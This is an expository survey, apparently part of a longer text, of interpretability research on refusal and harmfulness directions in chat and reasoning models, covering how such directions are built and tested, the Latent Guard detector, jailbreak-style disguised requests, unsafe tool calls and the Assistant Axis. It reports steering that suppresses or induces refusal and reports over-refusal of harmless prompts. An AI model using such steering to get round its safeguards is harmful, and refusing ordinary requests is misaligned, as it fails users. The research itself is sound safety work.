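Averaging over 128 prompts per set removes most of what is specific to individual instructions. Suppose the true averages are 20 apart and each activation also contains an unrelated component with norm 40. The noise in the difference between the computed averages then has a norm of about 40 × √(2/128), or 5, and the computed difference has a cosine of about 0.97 with the true one. With 32 prompts per set, the cosine would be about 0.89.

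Subtraction removes what the two sets share but keeps every systematic difference between them. The harmful instructions include requests for phishing ideas, and the harmless ones include questions about the benefits of going to college. The sets therefore differ in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses, and perhaps also in topic and phrasing. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the direction represents and that it could be "harm" or "danger". Later work treats harmfulness as separate from the refusal direction.

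To choose one candidate, they measured how strongly each could change the model's tendency to refuse on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation instructions. Writing out full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they estimated the tendency from the first token of the reply. Most model families begin their refusals with one or two typical tokens, such as "I" in Llama 3. If P is the total probability of those tokens, the estimate is

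refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

It is 0 when P is 0.5 and about 3.9 when P is 0.98.

They also ruled out candidates that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions, and all candidates from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output might be the unembedding vector of "I", in which case it would affect one word and we would learn little from it about how the model decides to refuse.

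The token position and layer that the search chose varied by model. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last template token. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the marker that ends the user's turn, four tokens earlier. The layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama 2 70B to just over three-quarters in Qwen 72B.

### Why a chosen direction needs a separate test

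A direction chosen for its effect on refusal on the validation prompts will show that effect there, so the result is not independent evidence that the direction works. Excluding the last fifth of the layers leaves 130 candidates in Llama 3 8B. If all were useless and their measured effects were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the best would show an effect of about 2.6. Neighbouring layers give similar vectors, so the real figure would be lower, but the best candidate would still look better than it is.

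Intervening on the chosen direction changed how often all 13 open chat models refused instructions that Arditi and colleagues had kept out of both training and validation. This is good evidence that the effect is real. It is weaker evidence that the direction works for every kind of request, because the harmless test instructions came from Alpaca, as the harmless training instructions did. Arditi and colleagues had also used the refusal metric to discard harmful instructions that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse. These are the borderline cases in which reading the projection would be most useful.

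A successful intervention also does not show that the projection sorts requests correctly. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal* with social-media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. They computed directions for six open-weight models from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and checked them on further general instructions. They then compared the projections for posts that a model refused to engage with to the projections for posts it answered.

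Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused post has a higher projection than a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report that the direction predicted refusals of these posts, even though a person disclosing distress is not making a harmful request. Refusing such a post can be a bad reply, so a high projection doesn't necessarily indicate safe behaviour.

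Goel and colleagues also set the five largest coordinates at each layer to zero before computing directions and projections. This keeps massive activations from dominating the result, but it discards whatever those coordinates contribute to refusal.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, only partly reproduced the intervention results. They constructed refusal directions for five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and interventions changed refusal as expected in only some of the models. However, they chose the layer where the difference in means was longest, within 35 to 85 per cent of the network's depth, instead of searching for the layer with the largest effect. Only one of the five directions met Arditi and colleagues' limit on side effects. The mixed results may therefore be due as much to the choice of layer as to how the models refuse.

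Choosing the longest difference in means also favours late layers, because norms grow with depth. Suppose the difference has length 10 in one layer, where the average norm is 50, and length 20 in a later layer, where the average norm is 200. Choosing the longest difference selects the later layer, although the difference is only 10% of the average norm there, compared with 20% in the earlier layer.

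### Choosing a direction by cosine

The first-token estimate works only if a model refuses in predictable words. "I" can also begin a helpful reply, and a refusal can begin with "Here's why". In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) therefore use activations instead of words to choose among the same kind of difference-in-means vectors. They select the candidate with the highest sum of two cosine similarities. The first compares the average activation on harmless prompts, after changing activations along the candidate, with the unchanged average on harmful prompts. The second swaps the two sets of prompts.

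In eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the chosen directions were generally about as effective as those chosen using first tokens. The selection still depends partly on output, because Siu and colleagues also exclude candidates that change the model's predictions too much on harmless prompts.

They compute the score only in the 10 per cent of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine, assuming that these layers represent refusal most strongly. Anisotropy makes this doubtful. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are (100, 10) and (100, −10) in one layer, and (30, 10) and (30, −10) in another. The averages are 20 apart in both layers, but their cosine is 0.98 in the first and 0.80 in the second. The cosine is lower in the second layer because the shared component is smaller, and it would be lower even if the layer had nothing to do with refusal.

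Siu and colleagues prefer cosine to distance because distance penalises differences in how strongly a behaviour is expressed. They also argue that cosine does not depend on the choice of origin. This is incorrect, because centring moves the origin and can change a cosine completely.

One test used a system prompt that made models refuse everything, so their first tokens no longer differed between harmful and harmless requests. The chosen direction could still make Qwen2.5-72B refuse 63 per cent of harmless requests when only the validation prompts included this system prompt, but just 1 per cent when the training prompts included it too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 100 to 95 per cent.

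If a model refuses both the harmful and the harmless requests, the difference between their mean activations cannot reflect whether it refuses. The difference then mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the selection method cannot fix this. A harmfulness direction may be enough to trigger refusal in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen2.5-72B.

### Reading a probe in standard deviations

The refusal direction can come from a linear probe instead of a difference in means. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe in *EmoRSS* to study why models refuse more harmless requests when the user sounds distressed. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they trained a logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, on the activation at the last input token to tell refused from answered requests. They then selected the layer where the probe did best, which was layer 22 in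 Llama and layer 25 in Qwen.

They standardised each coordinate before training. The weights β therefore apply to standardised activations, and converting them to a direction in the residual stream means dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation s:

wᵢ ∝ βᵢ / sᵢ

If two coordinates have equal weights in β but standard deviations of 1 and 50, the direction in the stream is proportional to (1, 0.02). Using β directly would give (1, 1), and the second coordinate would dominate the projection only because it varies more.

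Miao and colleagues scale w to length one and report the projection as

q = x·w / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the projections over ordinary requests. If σ is 4, a projection of 12 becomes 3. This makes readings easier to compare between models whose activations have different norms. It does not mean that the activation is three standard deviations above average, because the formula does not subtract the average projection. If that average is 10, the activation is only half a standard deviation above it.

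Taking the difference between two readings avoids this problem because the average cancels. Miao and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that made the same request, one after a calm opening sentence and the other after a distressed one. In both models, the distressed opening moved harmless requests towards refusal along w. When the models wrote full replies, the share of harmless requests they refused rose from 17.2 to 21.4 per cent for Llama and from 6.3 to 22.9 per cent for Qwen.

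The probes predicted refusal on held-out requests with AUROCs of 0.998 in Llama and 0.990 in Qwen. Most of the requests these models refused were harmful, and nearly all those they answered were harmless, so a probe could score well by detecting harm alone. At the refusal rates in the study's validation set, a perfect detector of harmful requests would score about 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen. The probes beat these scores, but by much less than they beat the 0.5 expected by chance.

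Moving activations by one σ towards refusal along the probe's direction, w, raised the share of harmless requests that Llama refused from 17.2 to 24.0 per cent, while a random direction lowered it to 15.6. In Qwen, both w and a random direction raised it from 6.3 to 8.9 per cent. Moving along w changed the relative probabilities of Qwen's first tokens more than the random direction did, but it did not lead to more refusals in full replies. Adding a scaled combination of related directions worked better in both models, so the probe may have found only part of what affects refusal in Qwen, despite its near-perfect AUROC.

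### Differences between constructions

Instead of searching for a layer, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) fixed three in advance, at about 36, 62.5 and 75 per cent of the network's depth, and used 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. A fixed layer may miss where the direction has the most effect, but it avoids the bias of picking the best of many candidates. The table compares this construction with the others.

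| Study | Prompts contrasted | Token position | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful and harmless | Any template token after the instruction | Effect on refusal |
| Siu and colleagues | Harmful and harmless | Any of the last five template tokens | Cosines between average activations |
| Miao and colleagues | Refused and answered | Last input token | Accuracy of the probe |
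| Goel and colleagues | Harmful and harmless | Last prompt token | Middle of the network, for prediction |
| Gupta and colleagues | Harmful and harmless | Last token before the reply | Longest difference in means |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | Harmful and harmless | Last prompt token | Fixed depths |

The refusal direction depends on which prompts are contrasted. Gupta and colleagues also computed directions from harmful requests alone, contrasting those a model had refused with those it had answered. These had cosines of 0.69 to 0.86 with the directions computed by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. The two kinds of direction are clearly related, but projections onto them can still rank requests differently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs a separate direction for each category of request that a model should decline.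 A projection is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it obtained the direction.

### A reading from Llama-3.1-8B

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used a refusal direction to compare multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions. The questions came from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that tests for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For the open version, they removed the four options and reworded questions that depended on them. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counted a question as often refused if the model declined it at least six times.

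The direction is the difference in means between prompts the model refused and prompts it did not, computed on a different dataset, BeaverTails. The readings are cosines at layer 11, taken at the fifth token from the end, which in this template is the marker that ends the user's turn.

| Prompts | Average cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference | About 0.03 |
| Often-refused questions, as multiple choice | About 0.035 to 0.038 |
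| Often-refused questions, open | About 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful reference | About 0.34 |

A cosine of 0.12 is hard to interpret alone. It is large compared with the cosines between random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions, which have a standard deviation of 0.016, but small on the full scale from −1 to 1, where it corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees. Neither comparison shows how the model treats a prompt with that cosine, and in another model, harmless prompts might average 0.12.

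The harmless and harmful references are 0.31 apart, so a reading of 0.12 is (0.12 − 0.03)/0.31, or 29 per cent, of the way from harmless to harmful. A multiple-choice reading of 0.035 is less than 2 per cent of the way. By this measure, the same questions look moderately like harmful requests in one format and almost exactly like harmless ones in multiple choice.

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a roughly threefold difference (0.12 against 0.035). That ratio treats a cosine of zero as neutral, although harmless prompts average 0.03. Measured from that average, the readings are 0.09 and 0.005, a ratio of 18. This ratio is also unstable, because a small error in the harmless average would change it greatly. Each reading's position between the two references is a better summary than either ratio.

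The references would not make a reliable refusal detector. A threshold halfway between them would be 0.185, and the average for open questions that the model refused in most attempts is well below that. The gap may arise partly because BeaverTails contains general requests and WMDP contains technical questions. Choosing a threshold also requires knowing how much individual prompts vary. The study shows the standard error of each average, which measures how precisely that average is known. For a group of 154 questions, the standard deviation between questions is about 12 times the standard error, so groups with clearly different averages may still overlap heavily.

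These readings are cosines, and projections would show a gap of the same proportions only if both formats produced activations with similar norms.

### Implications for safety benchmarks

In the multiple-choice version, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually declined in the open version. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a multiple-choice score is evidence of hazardous knowledge but does not show whether a model would refuse in ordinary use. They recommend reporting open-ended results as well.

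The refusal counts alone support this conclusion. The cosines help show whether the model represents the request as something to refuse but is forced to give a letter, or does not represent it that way at all. In Llama, the low cosine at the end of the user's turn suggests that the model does not represent the request as something to refuse, at least along this direction.

Besides offering answer options, the multiple-choice prompts told the model to output only a letter, while the open ones told it to answer as accurately as possible. Epifantsev and colleagues varied these instructions on multiple-choice questions that Llama often refused in the open version. The probability that the reply began with "I", as Llama's refusals usually do, was about 0.05 when the prompt demanded a single letter and about 0.34 to 0.52 when it didn't. The instruction therefore seems to matter more than the options.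 However, this experiment measured first-token probabilities, so it only indirectly explains the difference in cosine.

They also looked for the attention heads that contribute most to the answer letter. Disabling the top ten lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of "I" from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the model still mostly chose a letter, so these heads account for only part of the effect.

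The result for Qwen3-8B is only suggestive. At layer 16, the cosines were in the same order, but all were close to zero and the differences were noisy. Qwen refused only about 1.3 per cent of its open replies, compared with 10 per cent for Llama, so the comparison had only 40 refused questions that it answered correctly as multiple choice and 27 that it got wrong. Disabling its answer-letter heads didn't restore refusals. The study also read Qwen's activations at the last prompt token instead of at the end of the user's turn, so the weaker result could come from the position, the small sample or a real difference between the models.

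### From the reading to the reply

A projection taken at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its reply, measures how far one activation extends along an average difference between two sets of prompts. The same prompt and settings always give the same projection, but the reply can vary because the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If Llama refused an open question in three of ten attempts, the projection was the same in all ten, so it could at best predict how likely a refusal was.

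Even the first word of a reply doesn't reliably show whether it is a refusal. In Epifantsev and colleagues' data, 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals began with "I", but so did 1.7 per cent of its other replies. Because the other replies were far more numerous, they made up about 13 per cent of all replies beginning with "I". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested how well the probability of the longer opening "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B matched labels for complete replies. The AUROC was only 0.764, even though this probability is much closer to the text than a mid-layer projection is.

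Each token the model writes produces new activations, which can draw on all the text so far. A projection measured on the prompt cannot reflect information that appears only in the reply. Researchers can repeat the measurement at later tokens, but these differ from the template tokens used to compute the direction, so the original reference values no longer apply.

There are also different kinds of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a direction in Qwen3-1.7B for declining a question when the model doesn't know the answer. The tokens this direction promotes most are versions of "as", which begins phrases like "As an AI". The same opening words could come from a lack of knowledge or from a safety refusal, and the paper leaves open whether the two share a direction. Miao and colleagues describe another ambiguous case, in which a reply comforts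 a distressed user but neither refuses nor answers the request.

A model that can call software tools can act without writing a refusal or an answer. Gupta and colleagues gave five models harmful requests in a plain chat and matching versions with tools available, such as one for placing trades. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 per cent led to an unsafe call when it had tools. A lower projection onto the refusal direction just before the model responded predicted unsafe calls with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86, which means that it ranked between one in seven and one in four pairs of safe and unsafe responses in the wrong order.

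## Refusal, harmfulness and written reasoning as separate signals

A model may represent a request as harmful even when its projection onto the refusal direction is low. In Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice versions of hazardous questions had projections close to those of harmless prompts, but the model could still have represented the hazard along another direction. Experiments on other chat models have found a candidate, the harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests largely regardless of whether the model refuses them. Measuring a projection at the end of the prompt has a further limit in models that write out their reasoning before answering, because that reasoning can still change whether they refuse.

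### Two token positions and four groups of prompts

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it.

Sorting prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them gives four groups. Most of the information comes from the two groups in which the model behaved wrongly, by accepting harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words such as "kill". Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

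For each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of the two correctly handled groups to get two cluster centres. They then scored every other activation x by the difference between two cosines:

s(x) = cos(x, centre of refused harmful) − cos(x, centre of accepted harmless)

A positive score means that x is closer in angle to the refused harmful prompts. Subtracting one cosine from the other removes much of the effect of anisotropy. If the centres are (10, 1) and (10, −1), an activation of (10, 0.4) has cosines of 0.998 and 0.990 with them. The score is 0.008, so the activation is closer in angle to the first centre.

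The correctly handled groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so comparing them can't show which of the two the activations follow. Harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused make it possible to tell. On average, the activations of each of these groups were closer to one correctly handled group at one position and to the other at the other position.

| Group | Closer centre at the last instruction token | Closer centre at the last template token |
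|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. The grouping by harmfulness held across the layers of all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens. In the middle layers, the last instruction token was the only one where accepted harmful instructions and refused harmless ones both grouped by harmfulness in every model.

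The result for refused harmless requests is less certain because the accepted harmless prompts included XSTest questions. The refused prompts may lie near the centre of the accepted ones partly because they share a style. Style alone can't explain why the same prompts switch sides at the last template token. However, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that wrongly refused prompts overlapped with the prompts a model had answered, which conflicts with the switch.

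*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports another problem with XSTest, which can make harmfulness and refusal look more separate than they are. On that set, a direction for harmful content and one for refusal had a cosine of only about 0.1 in deep layers. A second set of prompts varied harmfulness and alarming wording independently. The model refused 59 per cent of harmless prompts with alarming words, 8 per cent of harmless prompts without them, and every plainly worded harmful prompt. Refusal mainly followed harmfulness, and the low cosine on XSTest came largely from the model refusing harmless prompts because of particular words. The harmless prompts refused in Zhao and colleagues' study may likewise show how models react to alarming words more than how they usually decide to refuse.

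### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction as the difference between refused and accepted instructions at the last template token. Adding either direction to the activations on harmless requests made models refuse. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Ordinary requests can't show whether the two directions do different things, because both lead to refusal.

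The reply-inversion test separates harmfulness from refusal by adding a question after the request, such as whether the prompt could cause harm. The model is told to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmless request should get "No", a word of refusal, and a harmful one "Certainly", a word of agreement. If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusals, adding it to a harmless request would keep the answer at "No". In Qwen2, adding it moved answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No".

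Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "No" for harmful requests, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues found similar results in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question.

The inversion test is stronger evidence than the clustering. Activations on harmful requests could cluster merely because the requests share topics or vocabulary, even if nothing later in the model depends on the difference between clusters. The inversion test shows how changing the activations affects the answer, and the two explanations predict different words in that answer.

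The contrast is less clear than it appears, because a vector with no effect would also leave an answer unchanged. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which is more informative because it suggests that the direction affects whether the model agrees or declines, whatever the question.

Zhao and colleagues also added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all the input tokens. They also worded the question differently for each model, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

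*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter version of the Llama test, which compared the direction with random ones of the same length, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama models.

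A result from Gemma-2-9B supports the idea that a direction computed from harmful and ordinary prompts encodes more than harmfulness. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added such a direction while the model was declining questions about itself, such as those about its system prompt. The model still refused, but its content-safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions.

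### How the choice of token and layer affects the separation

The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that in Llama-3.1-8B the cosine between them peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers, and the directions were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, steering caused the most refusals at layers 9 and 11. The two directions may therefore be hardest to tell apart near the layers where they affect refusal most.

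The token position can matter even more. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from later in the prompt. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, the cosine (after standardising) was 0.977, but the prompts used to compute them overlapped heavily there, so a high value was almost guaranteed. At a position within the written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49.

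A low cosine also needs its own baseline at the last template token, where the prompt ends and the reply begins. Reblitz-Richardson found that in four models, activations there vary as if they had only 8 to 15 dimensions, despite having thousands. In OLMo-3-7B, the 95th percentile of the cosine for random directions with matching covariance was 0.41 at that token. A cosine of 0.1 between two directions there is therefore unremarkable, although it would be large for random directions spread evenly over thousands of dimensions.

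Harmfulness readings can also change during the reply. Chua and colleagues studied disguised requests that models had answered. For some, the reading was low at the end of the prompt but rose once the model was writing the harmful text. They conclude that the model recognises the harm as it writes, but they computed the direction used for the reply by contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones, so a high reading may show only that the text so far resembles other harmful text. They also measured each group at the token where its reading peaked, which biases the readings upward.

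### A detector based on the harmfulness score

The harmfulness score should detect harmful requests that a model fails to refuse, if the model still represents them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues turned the score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers at the last instruction token and labels a request harmful if the result is above zero. They computed the cluster centres from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and compared the detector with Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier.

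The test prompts for each chat model were ones it had handled wrongly, so they differ between models. The table gives the percentage that each detector classified correctly.

| Test prompts | Llama 2: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 2: Latent Guard | Llama 3: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2: Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an added suffix | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
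| Harmful, in persuasive wording | 0.0 | 41.6 | 6.8 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 75.0 |
| Harmful, inside a longer script | 76.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 53.5 |
| Harmful, undisguised but accepted | 45.5 | 93.9 | 37.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 54.6 |
| Harmless but refused | 84.4 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 91.6 |

Latent Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. The largest gains were on persuasively worded requests, nearly all of which Llama Guard 3 missed. Latent Guard still missed 25 to 58 per cent of them, so the harmfulness score can be negative for a harmful request. Latent Guard needs almost no extra computation, since the chat model already produces the activations it uses.

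Part of Latent Guard's advantage may come from its examples, which were drawn from a pool that included other prompts from XSTest and Sorry-Bench. Those two collections also supplied the refused harmless and accepted harmful test prompts. Latent Guard did much worse on ToxicChat, a less familiar collection of real user conversations. Llama Guard 3 correctly flagged 47.2 per cent of unsafe inputs there, compared with 34.0 per cent for the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard and 31.7 per cent for the Llama 3 version. The Llama 2 version flagged 72.7 per cent, but it correctly passed only 35.3 per cent of safe inputs.

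### When reasoning models settle on a refusal

Reasoning models write a chain of thought between the prompt and the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the chain of thought affects refusal or the outcome is already settled when it begins. Each model wrote five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers per chain of thought. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and detailed compliance.

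If the reasoning affects the answers, scores should vary less among answers that share a reasoning text than among answers that share only a prompt. The table compares the average standard deviation of the scores in both cases.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
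| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The averages overstate the effect, because small sets of answers tend to vary less. Suppose a model complies in one of 25 answers by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Four of the five sets contain only refusals and have a standard deviation of 0, and the fifth has 0.4. The average within sets is therefore 0.08, less than half of 0.196, even though the reasoning had no effect. This makes the halving in the two DeepSeek models weak evidence, but the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

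Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one request, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused in all ten repeats with each of three reasoning texts and fully complied in all ten with each of the other two. All 50 runs had the same projection at the end of the prompt.

To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 such prompts per model. They kept a growing number of opening sentences from each reasoning text and had the model write the rest ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcomes often stopped varying after the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning gave mean scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 repeats. The same sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from the same larger model.

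In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined more gradually over the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models learned to imitate the form of deliberation without fully using it, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. The models also differ in size and family, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. If a model always refuses a prompt, the method doesn't show when the model decides, because it might decide before the reasoning or reach the same conclusion each time it reasons.

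### Directions from the prompt and from the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model. For the first, they contrasted prompts the model nearly always refused with prompts it nearly always answered, using activations averaged over the template tokens at the end of the prompt. For the second, they contrasted reasoning texts that always led to refusal with texts that always led to compliance, using activations averaged over all the reasoning tokens. The cosine between the two directions was generally low.

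They take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. It could also arise because they averaged over different tokens. The template tokens are the same for every prompt, but the reasoning before a refusal is likely to contain words such as "illegal" or "disallowed", so the second direction may partly represent those words. Intervening along either direction changed all four models' refusal rates, but less reliably than in chat models without written reasoning, and usually reduced the four models' performance on difficult reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent.

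*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that a direction from the end of the prompt determines little by itself. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, intervening along one such direction changed the outcome for between 39 and 94 per cent of 100 requests, depending on the reasoning before the answer. The result comes from a single model, but it agrees with the 50 runs in which the same prompt activation preceded opposite outcomes.

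Measuring the projection after the reasoning avoids this problem, but new text changes the activation in many directions at once, so a lower refusal projection need not reflect anything specific to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson varied the reasoning given to GPT-OSS-20B and found that the projection onto the refusal direction fell steadily as the text argued more strongly for answering. However, the projections onto about one in five random directions with matching covariance changed at least as much.

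### Whether a reading shows what a model believes

Zhao and colleagues call the averaged score the model's "belief" about harmfulness. At minimum, the score separates prompts that people labelled harmful from those they labelled harmless. The evidence supports somewhat more than this, at least in Qwen models, because moving activations along the direction also changes the answer to a direct question about harm. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness score for such requests hardly changed, which also supports the stronger claim.

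A belief that a request is harmful should apply across different kinds of harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. On sexual content from an OpenAI moderation dataset, Latent Guard correctly flagged 21.5 per cent of examples with Qwen2 and 27.1 per cent with Llama 3. Adding about 50 such examples to the harmful cluster raised these figures to 94.1 and 93.3 per cent. The activations evidently contained the relevant information, but the original score missed most of it. A negative score may therefore mean only that a request is unlike the harmful examples used to compute that cluster's centre.

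The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. They then subtracted different harmfulness directions from the model's representations of requests in that category and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. Subtracting the category's own direction changed every answer to "No", compared with 32 per cent of answers for the political campaigning direction and 52 per cent for the average over all categories. Qwen2 may therefore represent several kinds of harm separately, which a single score would combine.

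If a model stops refusing when someone writes a harmful request in code, its activations may no longer represent the request as harmful, or they may still represent the harm without triggering a refusal. The first problem calls for more or better safety training data, and the second for a stronger link between the representation of harm and refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates don't distinguish these cases.

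That study tried to do so by applying a trained probe to encoded prompts, but withdrew the analysis. The probe appeared to work on 14 encodings under a standard permutation test, but on only two under a stricter comparison with encodings that the model could not have decoded.

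## Projection onto the Assistant Axis as a measure of persona

The harmfulness and refusal directions concern how a model treats a single request. Researchers have also looked for a direction that tracks which character the model is playing, because a model that declines a request as an AI assistant may answer it as another character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed such a direction in three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The projection onto it distinguishes ordinary assistant replies from role-play, but is a much weaker guide to whether a reply will be harmful.

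### Constructing the axis

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and oracle. They wrote five system prompts for each role (instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations over all response tokens to get separate vectors for full and partial role-play of each role. For the default assistant, they used the same questions with either no system prompt or one that told the model to behave normally.

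The Assistant Axis is a difference in means:

axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the fully role-playing vectors

A higher projection means the activation is closer to the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues computed the axis at every layer but took most of their measurements at the middle one.

The Assistant Axis was checked against the principal components of the role vectors, the directions along which those vectors vary most. In all three models, the first component had roles such as bard and ghost towards one end and evaluator and consultant towards the other. Its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer.

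A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, so the two directions are related but far from identical. In Gemma, four components covered 70 per cent of the variation between roles; for comparison, random directions in a four-dimensional space have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.5. The position of the default assistant is better evidence than the cosine. On the first component, it lay within 3 per cent of one end of the roles' range, while on each of the next nine it was at least 27 per cent of the range from either end.

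The projection is averaged over tokens the model has already written, so it partly reflects the text itself. Lu and colleagues fed role-playing responses from the chat version of Gemma into its base version, which had no training as an assistant. The first component was almost the same in both versions (cosine 0.93). They conclude that the axis probably comes from pre-training. The result also suggests that a model can produce much the same projections just by processing text written in the style of an assistant or a storyteller.

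*Many Are My Names* (2026) supports this reading, suggesting that models may distinguish the assistant from a played role partly with the same features that distinguish the assistant from ordinary stories. The study builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the only direction for the assistant.

### Persona drift in conversations

Lu and colleagues use the term "persona drift" for a model's move away from the assistant persona during a conversation. To measure it, they had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 each on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They averaged the activations at each turn and projected each average onto the Assistant Axis.

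In conversations about coding and writing, the projection stayed in the assistant's usual range. It fell much lower when the simulated user talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of three models played the user.

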